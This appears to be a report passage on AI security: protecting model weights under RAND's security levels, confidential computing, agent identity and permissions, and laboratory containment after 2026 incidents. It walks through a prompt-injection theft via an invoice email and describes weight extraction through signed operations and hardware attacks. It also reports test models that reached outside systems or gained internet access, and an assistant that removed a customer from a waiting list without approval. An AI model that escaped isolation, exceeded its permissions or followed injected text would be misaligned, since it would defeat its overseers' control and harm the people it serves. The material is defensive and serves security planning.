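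According to RAND, intelligence services collect software flaws unknown to the software's makers and reuse them, so each further break-in costs much less than finding the flaw did. Of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists, eight are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but open to states. For these reasons, RAND stops trusting software and general-purpose computers at the most critical points from SL4 upwards.

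### SL4 and the slow cable

At SL4 a laboratory keeps its weights only in "protected setups", each physically separate from everything else, including the laboratory's own offices. A setup can be one server or a whole data centre. Every connection out of it passes through a specialised chip that accepts requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it further, and can't run any other code. An intruder who controls the office network therefore can't install a program on the chip.

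The laboratory also limits the speed of the connections in hardware, for instance by fitting cables with little capacity. RAND suggests that the total data sent out in a year should be no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights, though it says the figure needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. A thief with complete control of the server would still need two years to send out 100 gigabytes, which RAND cautiously assumes is enough for a useful copy. Raising the limit requires someone to enter the building and change the equipment, so an administrator cannot do it through software.

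Guards and digital systems also cover every route in, and even two people together can't reach the setup without further approval. Phones and laptops stay outside. Staff remove the machines' cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts and may fill the USB ports with epoxy resin. Activity logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder can't edit them.

SL4 also requires a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that handles the weights and approving it. Under the two-person rule alone, a thief who had taken over two engineers' laptops could propose a change from one at midnight, approve it from the other five minutes later, and remove it before anyone woke up. The delay gives colleagues a chance to notice, but a change proposed on Friday evening could still pass on Saturday evening without anybody looking, so a laboratory would do better to count working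 hours. RAND classes the delay as a software limit, which means that a sufficiently powerful administrator could lift it.

Finally, SL4 requires four independent layers of defence, twice as many as SL3. If, for illustration, an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of breaking each layer, two layers let the attacker through 9 per cent of the time, four layers 0.8 per cent, and the eight layers required for SL5 about once in 15,000 attempts. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one supplier made a component in all eight, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has corrupted that supplier, the risk can't fall below 5 per cent however many layers the laboratory adds.

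The output cap is much better suited to a model that only the laboratory's own staff use than to one that customers pay to use. A service that sends out 100 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, or 200 gigabytes, would use up the year's 50 gigabytes in six hours. RAND seems to apply the cap to each setup, so a laboratory could spread its customers over many setups, but it would need almost 1,500 of them. An attacker who controlled 20 could steal the whole model in a year by taking a different part from each.

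### SL5, an isolated network or a sealed module

One of RAND's two options for storing weights at SL5 is a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. Each disc or drive used to carry data out may have room for at most a hundredth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes, which allows a DVD but not a standard Blu-ray disc.

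The 50-gigabyte figure is surprisingly generous. The table compares RAND's suggested limits, assuming that a tenth of the file is enough for a thief.

| Limit | 1-terabyte model: time to take a tenth | 10-terabyte model: time to take a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| SL3, one interface: 1 per cent of the weights a year | 10 years | 10 years |
| SL4, all connections: 5 per cent a year | 2 years | 2 years |
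| SL5, isolated network: 50 gigabytes a month | 2 months | 20 months |

A laboratory at SL5 must also meet SL4, so the 5 per cent cap on cables presumably still applies, and the monthly figure mainly governs discs and paper. Even so, the people who approve each removal provide most of the protection for a 1-terabyte model, although the aim of relying on hardware and buildings is to avoid depending on people.

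The other way is to put the weights in a sealed module, like the hardware security modules that guard encryption keys but larger. The module would hold the whole model and do the computing internally. It could answer questions and do limited further training, but its circuits would have no way to output the weights. RAND takes the idea from root certificate authorities, the organisations whose signatures browsers rely on to check a website's identity. They have to use a very valuable key constantly without letting anyone copy it. Since only answers leave the module, RAND expects laboratories to use such devices to serve the public.

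In 2024 RAND knew of nobody who had built one. The specification also mistakenly calls for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for such devices, which has only four levels.

*AI Security Priorities* describes a similar device, the secure weight module, which has no operating system and stores the weights in memory that accepts them once and never releases them. The design might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended, which is impractical for an ordinary AI chip with billions of transistors. The module will be hard to build because existing security modules contain fairly simple circuits, while this one would need the computing power of a full AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. Leading firms estimate that resistance to state-level tampering will take 18 months to four years to develop. Even a perfect module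 would not prevent distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the original's outputs.

SL5 adds armed guards, weekly inspections for drill holes and swapped cables, and physical protection for senior officials and anyone who handles sensitive material. Nobody works on the system alone. Engineers are not allowed to plug in a device to repair the service if it breaks down, because security takes priority over keeping it running. Lost encryption keys cannot be recovered, because a recovery procedure would give an attacker another way in. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

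### What the SL5 Task Force would build

Thiergart and colleagues have begun writing a specification for that level. Their draft, still at version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare.

Thiergart and colleagues start with a network that has no outside connection, on which the laboratory develops, trains and uses its protected models. Inside it, further isolated segments called weight enclaves hold the weights and the few systems that must read them. Each enclave sits in a single building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. They give no figure for this limit because it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the laboratory is defending against.

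Inside an enclave, only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed may run, and interactive coding is forbidden. At present, a researcher studying a model can type a command, look at the result and try another, perhaps 50 times in an afternoon. If testing and signing took a day, 50 successive attempts would take 50 working days. Researchers would have to prepare experiments in batches or work out the method first on a less sensitive model outside the enclave.

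The rest of the isolated network is less strict, mainly so that AI models can do research there. A protected model can write experiments and run them in confined machines without a full human review of the code. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most to a laboratory close to automating its own research, where a model may be worth more for its internal work than for what customers pay. This is why they can forbid outside connections altogether. To save capacity on the capped link, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out.

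Two people must authorise any sensitive operation on weights or their keys, and at least one of them must be a weight custodian. The laboratory can enforce this rule by splitting a key so that neither half works alone. Custodians may enter "Red Zones", the rooms that give access to protected information, only in pairs. These rooms have no wireless devices, no windows unless safety rules require them, and a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind another person.

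By definition, every terminal on the isolated network must be in a Red Zone, even one in a city office far from the data centre, so the escort rule applies there too. If 300 researchers used the network, the laboratory would have to escort most of them all day or vet them as strictly as custodians, in which case the top level would no longer be a small group.

Red Zones also need shielding, because a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes work out what a computer is processing from its faint radio signals and changes in its power draw. Thiergart and colleagues want shielding and power conditioning around the rooms. For enclaves, they also want shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, though they leave open whether every rack needs that much. They are worried about the models as well as spies, since an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's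 emissions to send messages out.

These measures limit what goes out, but an attacker who wants to sabotage a model only has to get something in. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached the computers that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges even though they had no internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed whatever the software flags. They admit that the best available screening can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's poisoned data. Hardware can do little about that, because a laboratory has to let in some training data.

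### Why the work has to start years ahead

The task force wants laboratories to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to, by a target date of 2028 or 2029. Six months is long enough to write new access rules but not to build a shielded data centre, because the walls, floor and ceiling have to form one continuous barrier that builders plan into the structure from the start.

Chips take even longer to influence. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to have an identity built in during manufacturing, control over their own memory, and protection against tampering. Designers must include these features before they finalise a chip for production, because customers cannot add them afterwards. A laboratory that wants suitable chips in 2028 therefore has to influence designs well before then. Counted from early 2026, the estimated 18 months to four years for tamper resistance would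 end between the second half of 2027 and early 2030. Production comes after that, so the chips may not be ready in 2028.

Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, estimated in the conference talk *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with perhaps a few SL4 measures at the most advanced. She thought the effort was "probably about three years late". These were her impressions in May 2025 from working with the companies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force plans prototypes that work across a whole cluster and proposals for joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

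Preparing early gives a laboratory the option of stronger protection later without slowing its research today. But the laboratory still pays for shielding and special chips that it may never use, and a company competing for computing power may decide to spend the money on more servers instead. Thiergart proposed that governments could make the investment worthwhile by tying cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to a laboratory's security level.

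### How a chip can keep a secret from its administrator

Confidential computing protects weights while a model runs by decrypting them inside the chip, where the server administrator can't reach them. The details vary between manufacturers, but the process is roughly as follows.

1. During manufacturing, the maker builds a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. The chip now has an identity that nobody can copy by software.
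2. When the chip starts, it checks that the maker signed its internal software, and it records a fingerprint of each program that it loads.
3. The chip signs these fingerprints with its secret key and sends them to a key service that the owner of the weights controls. This signed report is the attestation.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match a list of approved software. If they do, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
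5. The server passes the encrypted weights to the chip. The chip first blocks the server from the part of memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts them.
6. The chip computes the answer with signed programs, encrypts everything it sends to neighbouring chips, and encrypts the answer before the server can reach it.

Confidential computing takes away much of a server administrator's power. An administrator who copies the disk, reads the memory or listens on the cable between two chips gets only encrypted data. The administrator can still switch the machine off or delete files, so confidential computing protects secrecy but does not keep the service running.

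Much of that power moves to the people who maintain the list of approved software and hold the signing keys. If an attacker gets one malicious program onto the list, a genuine chip will load it, produce a valid attestation and receive the weights. The list therefore needs at least as much protection as the weights. RAND tries to remove the problem by requiring that the key be created inside the protected hardware and never leave it. A laboratory would then have no key service for an attacker to target, but it would need a safe way to load the same model onto thousands of chips. RAND leaves that question open for its sealed modules.

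The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things but overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, though they considered it too immature for production in 2024. By early 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities*, Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into everyday use when models answer questions. Training had received less attention, although training systems hold equally sensitive data, methods and half-finished models.

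### Where the chips fall short

Current chips don't carry out all six of those steps by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips, the controls on memory and code depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. A flaw in the processor can therefore expose the AI chip as well. They want the AI chip to block the server's access without relying on any other part of the machine, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does.

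Approved programs can also be misused in combination. Suppose one signed operation multiplies an input table of numbers by a table of weights, and another returns a table to the user. Each is necessary, and harmless on its own. But an intruder could use only these signed operations to steal the weights, by multiplying them by the identity matrix (a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), which leaves them unchanged, and then having the second operation return the result. Engineers could have the chip enforce an approved order of operations, or merge each sequence into one large program that never releases its intermediate results. Whether either method is practical for training and for studying a model's internals is still unclear.

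Chip makers don't promise to protect against attackers with physical access, and this is the gap that matters most against a state. In 2025 several academic teams showed how easily someone with that access can exploit it. One attack, TEE.fail, used a device built for under $1,000 and placed between a server's processor and its memory to extract keys that processors use to prove their identity. The team showed that a stolen key could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Whoever holds such a key can forge an attestation that a machine is protected and collect the weights on an unprotected one. Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026 researchers described a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controlled the server interfere with a supposedly protected program.

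Confidential computing is still worth the cost despite these results, because it can stop a thief on another continent who steals an administrator's password but can't attach a device to a circuit board. Against a state, though, a laboratory can rely on the chip only if it also controls who touches it, so guards and the two-person rule have to protect against the attacks the manufacturer excludes. Confidential computing also makes incidents harder to investigate, because security staff can't simply look inside the protected area and their tools for monitoring it are still poor.

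### Can anyone keep a file in constant use from a state?

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They agreed least about the measures that would slow research most, and they argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered these limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would do little except harm legitimate work.

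Doubters make two arguments, the first about how hard the task is. A model in use must exist in readable form, often on thousands of machines that many people build, supply, guard and repair. An attacker can spend years trying and needs to succeed only once. RAND itself assumes that states have methods unknown to outsiders, and most of the state attacks its national security interviewees knew of had never become public.

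The other doubt is about what organisations actually do. In the doubters' experience, an organisation asks for the highest assurance, refuses once it hears what that requires, and then installs something weaker under the same name. SL5 encourages this because its isolated network may rule out outside customers, and because RAND wants all software to be either written internally or recommended by an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. The task force's draft would also have a laboratory's own security chief certify its Red Zones, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate would mean much.

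Proponents have a better answer to the argument about the task than to the one about organisations. They don't promise to stop every theft, and Thiergart aims partly to make attacks "a lot more expensive" and to buy time. A physical cap on outgoing data makes it much harder to steal a very large file over a network. An attacker who breaks in once can't take the model that night, and must either stay unnoticed for months or years or get people into the building to carry the data out. This holds even if defenders miss some software flaws, but the cap protects only large models, not research methods.

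Hardware also depends on people, including those who install the slow cable and guard the door. Thiergart and colleagues list private vetting among their open questions. A state that can't defeat the cable may find it easier to recruit the two people who are allowed to replace it. Frequently changing who works together makes this harder, because the state then has to recruit more people to be sure that two of them will be on duty at the same time.

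### The price of keeping sites apart

Another of their open questions is whether any long-distance link can be safe from a state. They would put two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on every connection between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic, but they still don't know whether that is enough. The US government certifies stronger devices for its own use, and a private laboratory would need the government's cooperation to get them. Traffic from a weight enclave must also travel in hardened, alarmed conduit as soon as it leaves the Red Zone, even though it is already encrypted. A company can install such conduit between neighbouring buildings, but hardly between Texas and California.

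The uncertainty matters because some laboratories want to train one model across several sites, often because no single site has enough electricity. Each site works on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the weights. Combining them every ten seconds would take 8,640 exchanges a day, and each exchange could be as large as the model itself. The draft bans direct links between enclaves and requires anything above the output cap to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) could cope by combining their changes once a day by courier.

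Couriers can carry enough data between training sites, but the wait between deliveries is a problem. A courier who takes two hours to deliver a 1-terabyte drive matches a connection of about 1.1 gigabits a second, and can carry more drives at little extra cost. Some published training methods let sites work alone for several hundred steps before combining results. If sites combine results every 500 steps and each step takes ten seconds, they need about 17 exchanges a day, far more than a daily delivery allows. Nobody has shown that a leading model trained with daily exchanges would perform as well as one trained the usual way.

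Daily couriers would also weaken the main defence. The output cap is meant to keep the model from leaving the building, but couriers would carry out about as much data as the model contains every day. A stolen drive is useless without its key, so protection would depend on encryption and on the people who handle the keys. RAND would let the weights themselves leave an isolated network only inside a sealed module, which is safer but doesn't yet exist.

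A laboratory could avoid the problem by training each model at a single site and sending only finished models elsewhere. This would slow training somewhat, require one very large supply of electricity, and give saboteurs a single target. For a company competing with a rival that trains across five sites, this may be the most burdensome requirement in the standard, and probably the first that management would ask to relax.

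### What would settle it

The most direct test is to hire very good attackers to try to steal the model. *AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for such exercises second among its most cost-effective proposals. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing, and the agenda discloses this conflict of interest. It still makes a fair point that commercial teams can imitate criminals and some state groups, but none can fully imitate a state's top-priority operation.

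As a remedy, it proposes giving the testers advantages that a state would have gained for itself. They would start with an employee's login, the network access that an unknown software flaw would give, entry to the buildings and complete knowledge of the design. They could plant malicious software and try to manipulate staff. The laboratory would then have deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent ones, and the testers would try again. Government teams that know how foreign services work would do this better than any company.

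Such a test could check the central claim of this view, that no account can lift the last limit. If the claim is right, testers who hold every administrator account should still be unable to send out data faster than the cable allows. If they can, the design is wrong. The test would be fairly cheap and take only weeks, so a laboratory could run it long before building anything else in the standard.

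The broader claim, that a state would fail, is much harder to support, because a failed attack proves little. Some proponents call a system state-proof if a state's top-priority attempt at theft would fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time over two years. To show a failure rate of at least 80 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a laboratory would need 14 independent exercises in which the attackers failed every time, and for 90 per cent it would need 29. Each exercise would have to match an operation with up to 1,000 specialists and $1 billion. No laboratory will pay for that, and testers can't lawfully do some of what a state would do, such as threatening a custodian's family.

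## The case for treating AI agents as privileged accounts

One view is that organisations should manage AI agents under the same scheme as their administrators, with separate accounts, narrow permissions and a log of what each agent did. Like a human administrator, an agent needs passwords, keys or tokens to send messages, change files or run commands. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to redirect it, although nobody can bribe or threaten it. It may also work for hours with nobody watching, and it can make more requests in a minute than a person makes in an hour.

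Governments have largely accepted this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". The agencies also want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, which many firms would find inconvenient.

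### How an agent gets its access

Agents usually get access through delegation, a service account or a stored key, and one agent may use all three.

Under delegation, an employee clicks "allow" and the service that holds the data issues a token, which the agent attaches to each later request. OAuth, a widely used standard for such permissions, can limit the token to certain actions, such as reading a calendar without changing it. Organisations often grant much more access than the task needs. The agencies' examples include an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

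An agent with a service account uses the same machine account no matter who is asking, which exposes it to the confused deputy problem that researchers found on the cloud platforms. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent write access to its computers' entire file systems so that it can install updates. An insider who is not in the IT group asks the agent to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

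A stored key is usually an API key in a settings file. Agents that share a key are as hard to tell apart as developers who share one.

Delegation is less safe than it looks. The agent can never do more than the employee, but an employee's rights are much wider than any single task requires, and people use judgement before exercising them. A finance manager who is allowed to pay suppliers would not pay a stranger just because they asked. *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*, from the advisory firm ADAPT, argues more generally that a role given to a person assumes that the person interprets the context before acting.

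A model can't be relied on for that judgement, because it receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and can't always tell which parts to obey. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in emails or documents, a technique called prompt injection. The access check doesn't help, because it establishes only that the employee is allowed to do what the agent requests. An attacker who could never log in as the finance manager can therefore use the manager's rights by sending one message.

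### An email assistant before and after

Suppose the finance manager at the 300-person example company has an AI assistant that reads email, finds documents and pays suppliers. On the first day, the manager clicked "allow" once. The resulting token covers the whole mailbox, all 40,000 files the manager can open, and payments up to the manager's own limit of £20,000. The token renews automatically until somebody cancels it.

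An email that looks like an ordinary invoice contains hidden text telling the assistant to send recent contracts to an outside address, change the supplier's bank details, pay the invoice and delete the email. Each system checks the token and finds it valid. When the manager gets back from lunch, the contracts and the money have gone, and the logs attribute every step to the manager.

The company could narrow the assistant's access as follows.

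| Access | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The manager's own | A separate account; logs name both the assistant and the manager |
| Mailbox | Read, send and delete | Read new messages and write drafts, which the manager sends |
| Files | All 40,000 | Read 600 files in the suppliers' folder |
| Payments | Change bank details; pay up to £20,000 | Prepare a payment to a supplier already on file, which the manager releases |
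| Web | Any site | None |
| Duration | Until somebody cancels it | Ten minutes for each task |

If the same email arrives now, the assistant may still try to follow the hidden text, since narrower permissions don't make the model better at recognising malicious instructions. But it can't open contracts outside the suppliers' folder, change bank details or delete the message. It can still put something confidential into a draft or prepare a payment for the wrong amount, and a hurried manager might approve either. The likely worst case is a few leaked supplier documents and an overpayment to a genuine supplier, who can return it.

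ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends similar limits for payments. Its example agent may prepare transfers and reconcile invoices, but it may not create suppliers, change account numbers, approve payments or release funds. Under the six agencies' advice about low-risk tasks, the assistant would probably not handle payments at all. That seems right for a company with a few dozen invoices a month, because the manager would spend perhaps an extra hour or two on them and the company would avoid the largest possible loss.

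A company with thousands of invoices could instead use separate agents for separate functions, which the agencies also recommend. One agent would read the email and return only a supplier chosen from a list, an invoice number and an amount. Another would prepare the payment from those items without seeing the email. Hidden text in the email could still falsify an amount, but its instructions couldn't reach the agent with access to payments. This works only if the fields reject free text, because an invoice number field that accepts whole sentences would let the attacker's instructions through.

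### Identity, tokens, approval and an off switch

An agent without its own account is hard to limit and harder to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want each agent to have a distinct identity and its own cryptographic keys, both listed in a registry, and systems to refuse any agent or key not listed there. Microsoft's agent roles control who may create such accounts.

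The registry entry should also name a human owner who is responsible for the agent's permissions and whom security staff can call at night. If the owner leaves, the company should give the agent a new owner or switch it off. The registry also serves as the inventory if someone regularly compares it with the agents that are running. Otherwise it will omit any agents that were never registered.

Once the assistant has an identity, the company can replace its permanent token with one issued for each task, such as handling a single invoice.

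1. The assistant proves its identity to the company's authorisation server with a certificate that it received when it started running, so no developer has to store a key.
2. It requests permission to prepare one payment on the finance manager's behalf.
3. The server checks that the registry lists the assistant, and that the assistant and the manager each have the right to prepare payments. Because both must have it, an employee without payment rights can't gain them through the assistant, and the assistant can't use the manager's other rights.
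4. The server issues a token that names both of them, works only with the payment system and expires after ten minutes.
5. The payment system checks the token and the current rules at every request, then logs both names.

The repeated check in the last step closes a gap that the agencies illustrate with a customer-support agent whose rights are checked only when it starts. An attacker who has taken over one of the agent's outside components keeps using that old permission to reach customers' accounts. According to ADAPT, the Coalition for Secure AI also calls for short-lived credentials and for tokens that preserve both identities. These measures don't stop a misled agent from misusing a valid token during the ten minutes it lasts, so the token's scope matters as much as its lifetime.

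Much of the technology needed already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, lists standards that could be adapted to agents. These include OAuth; SPIFFE, which issues identities to running programs; and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools, which uses OAuth. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate these standards in working systems. For now, the project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not yet help companies handle requests from those agents.

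The paper also raises the question of how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. This is easy for the invoice assistant, whose task never changes. An agent investigating why sales fell in March might need the sales records, the price list or the complaints inbox, and it can't tell which until it starts work. The six agencies suggest beginning with little access and adding more after evaluation. The agent could also request extra access partway through, but somebody would then have to judge the request. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to its co-author Galluzzo (2026) in the November conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

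Some actions need a person's approval however narrow the agent's token is. The agencies name system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, and they insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on news reports of a small case that shows why approval matters. An AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had also removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

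The approval request should come from the system that will carry out the action. If a misled assistant writes the request, the manager may see only "Pay the usual paper supplier". The payment system can show the account number and whether the company has paid it before.

The agencies also want operators to be able to interrupt an agent, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that advice. A working off switch has to stop the model from taking further actions and also cancel the agent's credentials. If the company only stops the model, a script the agent started earlier may keep running with a valid token. If it only cancels the credentials it knows about, the agent may still have others. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from any that staff miss.

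### What the laboratories changed

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing reached outside companies' systems in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that Anthropic and Meta have revealed similar incidents.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its first changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). They include stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models, fewer standing privileges, and network controls meant to stop one compromised program from reaching the internet or other internal networks by itself. Monitoring software also examines how the models use their tools. If it finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work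 unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Despite these changes, a research model gained limited internet access during training in September, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents in training can still use browsers and other tools, but on stored copies of web pages, and they may communicate only with authorised agents.

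After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had its own agents attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. Ordinary companies could learn from this, because a list of an agent's permissions rarely includes the logging service that the agent's machine can also reach. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI repaired the faults and tightened the network, but that the company says complete isolation isn't yet feasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. It also reports that Anthropic has switched off live web access in its internal evaluations.

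OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) groups the measures into three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on restricted privileges, virtual machines and a barrier that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, staff can give a model access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems once they begin using it. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

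The review of a model before staff use it is therefore also a decision about access, probably the most important one. A model that passes moves from a closed network to the tools of employees, some of whom complained to Reuters that staff could read most of the company's code. Narrowing each employee's own access limits what an agent working for that employee can reach.

OpenAI has also built a central way to halt research jobs. Its *Control Room* promises to stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the mechanism. Every job gets an identification number when it starts, and a job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to run. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with a central service whether the number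 is still authorised. Cancelling the number cuts off the job's output, but this can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly reuses the results of earlier checks. If the central service fails, every request is refused.

The check sits in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly rewrite their own programs, and a halt built into each program would fail wherever somebody forgot to include it. But the halt does only part of what an off switch has to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the surrounding process may keep running after the model stops, and that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the halt or how many false alarms have triggered it.

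The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent that takes one action a second could take about 3,600 actions in that hour. Monitoring software can also order the stop itself, which would remove most of the delay but interrupt more legitimate work.

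These measures go further than this view requires because the laboratories have to plan for a model that looks for ways around its limits. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on isolation alone. An insurer using a released model to process invoices is more likely to be harmed by hostile text or a careless setting, and narrower permissions deal with much of both problems.

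### Too fast for approval and too many to review

Companies already buy privileged access management software to control their administrators' access. A typical product keeps the passwords to powerful accounts in a vault, lends them out after a request, and records the session. ISACA objects that these products are designed around human behaviour, pace and oversight, none of which applies to agents.

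The objection holds where a control depends on a person keeping up with the agent. A human with a two-hour administrator role might make 50 changes, but an agent making one change a second could make 7,200, and nobody would watch the recording. Similarly, if an agent sends 400 approval requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the approver needs three hours and 20 minutes, and will soon start clicking "yes" without reading. If only 15 of those requests are for irreversible actions and software can check the rest against rules, the approver needs less than eight minutes.

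Much of the alarm about AI agents comes from firms that sell security products or services. ISACA's article takes its warning that agents may accumulate permissions from Omada, which sells identity-management software, and its breach costs from IBM, which sells security services. An article on KBI.Media asserts that AI programs in many organisations already have more access than individual employees, and concludes that companies need a comprehensive identity security strategy. The six agencies, which have no product to promote, make the milder claim that controls for human users "do not always translate effectively" to agents. This seems more accurate, because ordinary programs have used machine accounts for decades without waiting for human approval, and certificates, short-lived tokens and automatic checks can run as fast as an agent does. A company may need to replace its approval queue,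 but it can keep the same security principles.

Giving every agent its own identity and permissions could also produce more records than anyone can review. If each of the 300 employees had three agents with 12 permissions each, the company would have 10,800 permissions to check. At 20 seconds each, a quarterly review would take 60 hours, and managers who already approve lists they don't understand would approve these too. Agents that create other agents would lengthen the list between reviews. ISACA says that most agents are unknown to IT departments, but gives no count. The agencies also warn that long chains of agent actions produce large, repetitive logs in which investigators struggle to find anything useful.

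Short-lived tokens expire without a review, so only the rules for issuing them need checking. The company could base its 900 agents on ten templates, such as "invoice assistant" or "meeting scheduler", and review 120 permissions in 40 minutes. Each agent would still be limited by the rights of the employee it works for, so the templates would not need to distinguish between a junior clerk and a director. But one excess permission in a template would spread to about 90 agents at once, much as excess permissions in the cloud platforms' default roles spread to their customers.

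## Cloud or on-premises: whose infrastructure to trust

Administrator roles, limits on employee access and agent accounts all depend on infrastructure such as the service that checks logins and the system that protects encryption keys. An organisation can run this infrastructure in its own building ("on-premises") or rent it from a cloud provider. People disagree about whether the provider's stronger security staff make up for the power the provider gains over the organisation's data.

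Suppose a small hospital with 300 staff, four of them in IT, wants a model to draft discharge letters from clinicians' notes. This is a hard case for both cloud and on-premises hosting, because the records are very sensitive and the IT department is tiny.

### Nine things to have in place first

The hospital needs the same nine things in place before its access rules will work, wherever the model runs. The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run infrastructure is important.

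An identity provider is the service that holds everyone's account and confirms to other programs who is logging in. Without one, each program keeps its own accounts. When a nurse leaves, IT has to close a dozen accounts and will probably miss one. Staff also reuse passwords. RAND notes that in 2012 hackers got into Dropbox with an employee's reused password, which had leaked from LinkedIn.

A device inventory lists every computer, phone and printer that is allowed to connect. Without one, the system can't enforce a rule such as "company laptops only", because it can't tell a company laptop from any other. A breach at the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, where an intruder used a flaw in media software to record the employee's typing. A fix for the flaw had been available for over two years.

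A key-management system stores and protects encryption keys, and a secrets store does the same for the passwords and API keys that programs use. Without key management, the key often ends up on the same disk as the data it encrypts, and a thief who copies the disk gets both. Without a secrets store, developers paste passwords into their code. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to the code-hosting service GitHub contained an unprotected secret.

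Separated networks stop an intruder on one device from reaching all the others. Attackers who breached the American retailer Target started with a heating and ventilation contractor's access and reached the financial details of 110 million customers. Visitors' Wi-Fi and old medical scanners can give attackers similar ways into a hospital.

Tamper-resistant logs matter most after a break-in. If the intruder can delete the log, the hospital won't know whose letters the intruder read and may have to warn every patient.

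Unpatched software lets attackers use publicly known flaws. Between 2015 and 2018, criminals using SamSam ransomware broke into systems through flaws dating from 2010 to 2012. RAND's patching deadlines get shorter at each security level. Live servers must get security updates within 21 days at SL2, and critical updates within seven days at SL3.

Backups protect against loss, which RAND's levels hardly cover because they deal with theft. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no copy elsewhere. The hospital could download a published model again, but not its own prompts, settings and trained versions. It needs to back these up and practise restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

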